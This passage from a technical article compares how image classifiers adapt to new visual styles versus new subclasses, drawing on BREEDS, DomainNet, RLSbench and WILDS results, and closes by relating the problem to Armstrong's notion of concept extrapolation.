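Batch-norm adaptation comes close to this kind of subtraction, because it adjusts every image with the same new values. If the explanation is right, batch-norm adaptation should help with new styles and do little for new subclasses. In RLSbench, it gained 8.8 points on Camelyon17, 6.6 on VisDA, 1.1 on Office-Home and 0.2 on DomainNet, and lost 1.4 on BREEDS. With both corrections for label proportions, it still scored 0.2 points below re-weighted standard training on BREEDS, so a change in label proportions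 does not seem to be hiding a large gain.

Camelyon17 is the most informative case because its network also started from random weights. Hospitals stain tissue differently, which changes the colour of both healthy and cancerous samples. The DomainNet result fits less well. Turning a photograph into a sketch replaces filled areas with outlines, and shifting and rescaling the features may not be enough to undo that.

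In experiments by Shen and colleagues, replacing the usual augmentation with SwAV's stronger crops, blurring and colour changes raised the accuracy of standard training by 11.0 points on DomainNet, far more than on Living-17 or Entity-30. This may be because removing the colour from a photograph imitates part of the change from photographs to sketches for every category, while no general-purpose alteration turns one subclass into another, such as an orangutan into a gorilla.

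Alignment can still help with new subclasses, even without a change shared across categories. DANN can learn a different adjustment for each category, moving gorillas in one direction and polar bears in another. It has to learn these adjustments without target labels, which makes mismatches more likely, but its 8-point gain on Living-17 suggests that it can find useful adjustments.

A more direct test would train a classifier to tell source from target images in 16 superclasses and then apply it to the remaining one. If the domains differ in style, the classifier should still tell them apart there. With randomly chosen subclasses, its accuracy should be close to 50% on average.

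### How far apart are source and target?

Another explanation is that the old and new subclasses in BREEDS already look alike, so alignment has less to improve. Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell source from target within one category, and a higher error rate means that the two are closer. The classifiers were given strongly altered versions of the pictures themselves, and their average error rate was 36.6% on Living-17 and 27.4% on DomainNet.

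By this measure, the old and new subclasses in Living-17 are closer than two styles in DomainNet. The order is the same in SwAV's features (12.7% and 7.5%) and in DANN's (18.0% and 13.6%). The exact values depend on the network and on the amount of training data. In DomainNet's raw images, for instance, two styles of one category were easier to tell apart than two categories in one style, but in CLIP's features they were harder to tell apart. Shen and colleagues advise using the values only as relative estimates.

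If alignment can achieve less when two styles are close, DANN should gain less on pairs of styles that are hard to tell apart. The table shows the measured errors and DANN's gains under strong augmentation, averaged over the two directions for each pair of styles.

| Source and target | Error in telling them apart (%) | DANN's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and sketches | 21.5 | 11.8 |
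| Photographs and clip art | 23.1 | 9.5 |
| Sketches and paintings | 24.3 | 8.2 |
| Sketches and clip art | 30.2 | 10.3 |
| Paintings and clip art | 31.4 | 4.2 |
| Photographs and paintings | 33.6 | 4.8 |
| *Old and new subclasses in Living-17* | *36.6* | *8.0* |

Within DomainNet, DANN tended to gain more when the styles were further apart. If Living-17 followed the same trend, DANN would gain about 4 points there. It actually gained about twice that, so the closeness of source and target does not explain the results on new subclasses.

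The three pairs that include paintings also have the three smallest gains. Paintings differ from one another more than sketches do, so they may have less of a shared style for DANN to remove. Six pairs are too few to separate this from the effect of distance.

The errors show how large the difference is within each category but not whether all categories change in the same way, so they cannot confirm the explanation based on a shared change.

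Shen and colleagues compared the weights learned for each category in SwAV's features from source labels with those learned from target labels. The average cosine similarity was 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet. The features that identify an ape thus seem to change less between the source and target subclasses of ape than the features that identify a clock change between photographs and sketches. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ in size and number of categories, but it also suggests that a new subclass need not be a larger change than a new style.

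### Which layers need to change?

If new styles and new subclasses change images in different ways, they may require changes to different parts of a network. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* by retraining one block of layers in a source-trained network on a few labelled target images, leaving the other layers unchanged.

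They give a simple reason to retrain the first layer when the images are damaged. Consider a network $f(x) = v^\top \sigma(Bx)$, where $B$ is the first layer, $v$ is the last and $\sigma$ is a fixed function applied to each number in between. Suppose that the damage turns every image $x$ into $Ax$, for example by halving its brightness, and that $A$ can be inverted. Replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ then restores the original outputs:

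$$v^\top \sigma(BA^{-1}Ax) = v^\top \sigma(Bx).$$

Changing only the last layer may fail because the old first layer may have lost information that the classifier needs. For new subclasses, no such $A$ exists, since a photograph of a gorilla is not an altered photograph of an orangutan.

The table gives target accuracies in per cent. CIFAR-10-C contains small photographs with noise, blur and other damage.

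| Dataset | No retraining | All layers | Best single block | Location of that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | first |
| Living-17 | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | middle |
| Entity-30 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | middle |

Retraining only the first block worked best for damaged images, while retraining only a middle block worked best for new subclasses. This fits the idea that early layers respond to edges and colours, while later layers combine them into parts of animals and objects. On Living-17, though, retraining the best block beat full retraining by only 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

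These experiments use labelled target images, 50 per superclass on the BREEDS tasks, so they do not show what an unsupervised method could achieve. The ResNet-50 was also pretrained on ImageNet, which includes the target subclasses. This explains why its accuracy on Living-17 was as high as 80.7% before any retraining.

A second test on Living-17, with an image network from CLIP, shows a clearer difference between blocks.

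| Part retrained | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6 |
| First layers | 74.6 |
| Block 1 | 75.3 |
| Block 2 | 81.6 |
| Block 3 | 86.1 |
| Block 4 | 82.9 |
| Last layers | 72.6 |
| All | 77.3 |

Yet Kumar and colleagues reached 87.6% with the same type of CLIP network by fitting only a last layer, using only source labels. Lee and colleagues' training on the source data had probably damaged CLIP's features before they began to adapt the network. Retraining block 3 may have repaired that damage, in which case its success is weaker evidence of where a network represents subclasses.

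Lee and colleagues also tried a version without target labels, in which the network learns to make confident, consistent predictions on altered views of each test image. Adjusting only the first layer raised accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images from 67.8% to 75.4%, compared with 69.7% when they adjusted every layer. They ran this version only on damaged images. Running it on BREEDS, adjusting one block at a time, would show whether adjusting the middle layers still works best without target labels.

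### Data from real deployments

In practice, new styles and new subclasses often occur together. A satellite image classifier applied to another region has to handle different landscapes and different types of building. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tests adaptation methods on eight datasets with such shifts, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides, satellite images and product reviews.

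On unseen subclasses, most of the methods failed to beat standard training. All but one of the same implementations did beat it in adapting from photographs to sketches in DomainNet. Success on a style benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on other shifts.

The clear gains were on two image datasets, Camelyon17 and FMoW. On Camelyon17, SwAV reached 91.4% accuracy and Noisy Student 86.7%, compared with 82.0% for standard training. On FMoW, Noisy Student was the best method and raised accuracy in the region with the lowest accuracy from 34.8% to 37.8%. This was only about an eighth of the gain from training with labels for the previously unlabelled images, which raised accuracy to 58.7%.

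In Sagawa and colleagues' tests, DANN scored 68.4% on Camelyon17, nearly 14 points below standard training, whereas in RLSbench it gained almost 10 points on the same dataset. Sagawa and colleagues tested on a single new hospital, while RLSbench averages over two new hospitals and the training hospitals. DANN's accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Its gain on Camelyon17 is therefore unreliable evidence that alignment works well when all categories change in the same way. Batch-norm adaptation, which Sagawa and colleagues did not test on Camelyon17, is better evidence for that explanation.

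### Three readings of a correct answer

Suppose a network trained on gibbons and orangutans labels a photograph of a gorilla "ape". The network could have reached the right answer in at least three ways, so the label alone doesn't show that it extended the concept.

The model may have learned a *general rule*, for example that apes have a flat face, long arms and no tail. The rule would apply to gorillas because they have these features, however different they look otherwise.

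The label may instead have spread among similar images. During adaptation, the network learns that some gorilla photographs resemble orangutan photographs, and that other gorilla photographs resemble the first ones. It can then extend the label from the orangutans to the first gorillas, and from those to the others, without learning what apes have in common.

Or the new subclass may lie *between known ones*. Let $g(\phi) = w^\top \phi + b$ be the score for "ape" minus the score for "monkey", where $\phi$ is a list of features. If the features of a gorilla are a mixture of those of a gibbon and an orangutan, $t\phi_1 + (1-t)\phi_2$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, then

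$$g\big(t\phi_1 + (1-t)\phi_2\big) = t\,g(\phi_1) + (1-t)\,g(\phi_2).$$

If the gorilla's features are a mixture of those of the two known apes, any last layer that gives both apes positive scores also gives the gorilla one, and so classifies it correctly, whether or not the features amount to a concept of apes. Real photographs will rarely be exact mixtures, but a dog breed missing from the training data may come close to a mixture of breeds the network was trained on.

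These readings make different predictions.

| | General rule | Spreading labels | Between known subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network need unlabelled photographs of the new subclass? | no | yes | no |
| What happens to a new subclass unlike any known one? | it gets the right label | it gets the right label if a chain of similar images leads to it | it often gets a wrong label |
| After adapting to gorillas, does accuracy rise on chimpanzees that the network has never seen? | yes, if adaptation improved the rule | only if they resemble gorillas | only if they now lie between known apes |

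In Living-17, a network given standard training, without target images, correctly classifies more than half of the photographs of new subclasses. Labels cannot have spread through unlabelled target photographs, so the network must have learned some general rule or be interpolating between known examples. Accuracy falls when the source and target subclasses are further apart in the hierarchy, which is evidence against a fully general rule.

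Su and colleagues found a smaller loss on species photographs, where networks train on thousands of species. This would also be expected if new species often lie between known ones. But learning from many species might produce a better rule too, so this result does not show which explanation is right.

The gains from *adaptation* look more like the effect of spreading labels. In the STOC experiments, about three-quarters of the gain appeared only when training included unlabelled photographs of the new subclasses. The style experiments of Shen and colleagues suggest the same for contrastive pretraining. The estimated links between images explained 78% of the variation in SwAV's accuracy across DomainNet's style combinations, and 79% and 60% for two versions of MoCo.

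The links predicted the other methods less well. They explained 23% to 51% of the variation for DANN, and at most 22% for SENTRY. The SENTRY result is surprising for a form of pseudo-labelling, since the theory of Cai and colleagues also depends on such links. SENTRY's collapse on the combinations with low starting accuracy may have hidden the links' effect.

A network can also spread labels and learn a general rule together. Once it labels gorillas as apes, it trains on a wider range of apes and may stop relying on features that gorillas lack, such as reddish fur. An experimenter could test whether it has learned a general rule by choosing held-out subclasses that vary in how closely they resemble those used for adaptation. For example, a mammal classifier could adapt to unlabelled dogs and then be tested on unfamiliar dog breeds and whales. If its accuracy improved only on dogs, the rule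 it had learned would not extend to mammals in general.

### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term *concept extrapolation* for a related problem. A system learns a concept or goal in a limited set of situations and then has to extend it safely to new ones. This is difficult because several concepts may fit the training examples equally well but give different results in new situations. For instance, a system that learned to recognise happy people from pictures of smiles might have learned "happy" or "smiling", and only "smiling" applies to an unhappy person who fakes a smile.

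BREEDS contains a simple form of this problem. Gibbons and orangutans fit the concept "ape", but they also fit "long-armed animal that lives in trees", which describes adult gorillas poorly. A network does better on the target if it has learned a concept that covers the new subclasses.

The benchmark leaves out the harder part, deciding which subclasses belong together, because editors settled this from WordNet and their own judgement before any network was trained. The test measures how often a network's answers match theirs. A network gets full credit for a lucky guess but loses credit for a sensible alternative, such as calling knee pads garments when the answer key lists them as footwear. BREEDS also gives no credit for indicating that the training examples fit more than one answer.

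The right label is more likely to be in doubt for a new subclass than for a new style. Someone who draws a clock intends it to be a clock, so the label is rarely in doubt. Whether a new subclass belongs to a category can depend on convention. Biologists count humans as apes, while everyday speech usually does not, and unlabelled photographs of people would not show which usage a label follows, however many there were.

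Current networks may also be poor at noticing such cases, since Su and colleagues found that confidence falls relatively little on unfamiliar subclasses.

A test closer to Armstrong's problem could have a network generate several ways of extending a category, then provide labels for images on which they disagree. Lee and colleagues raised accuracy on Entity-30 from 58.6% to 79.3% by retraining every layer on only 1,500 labelled target images, which were not chosen to settle such disagreements.
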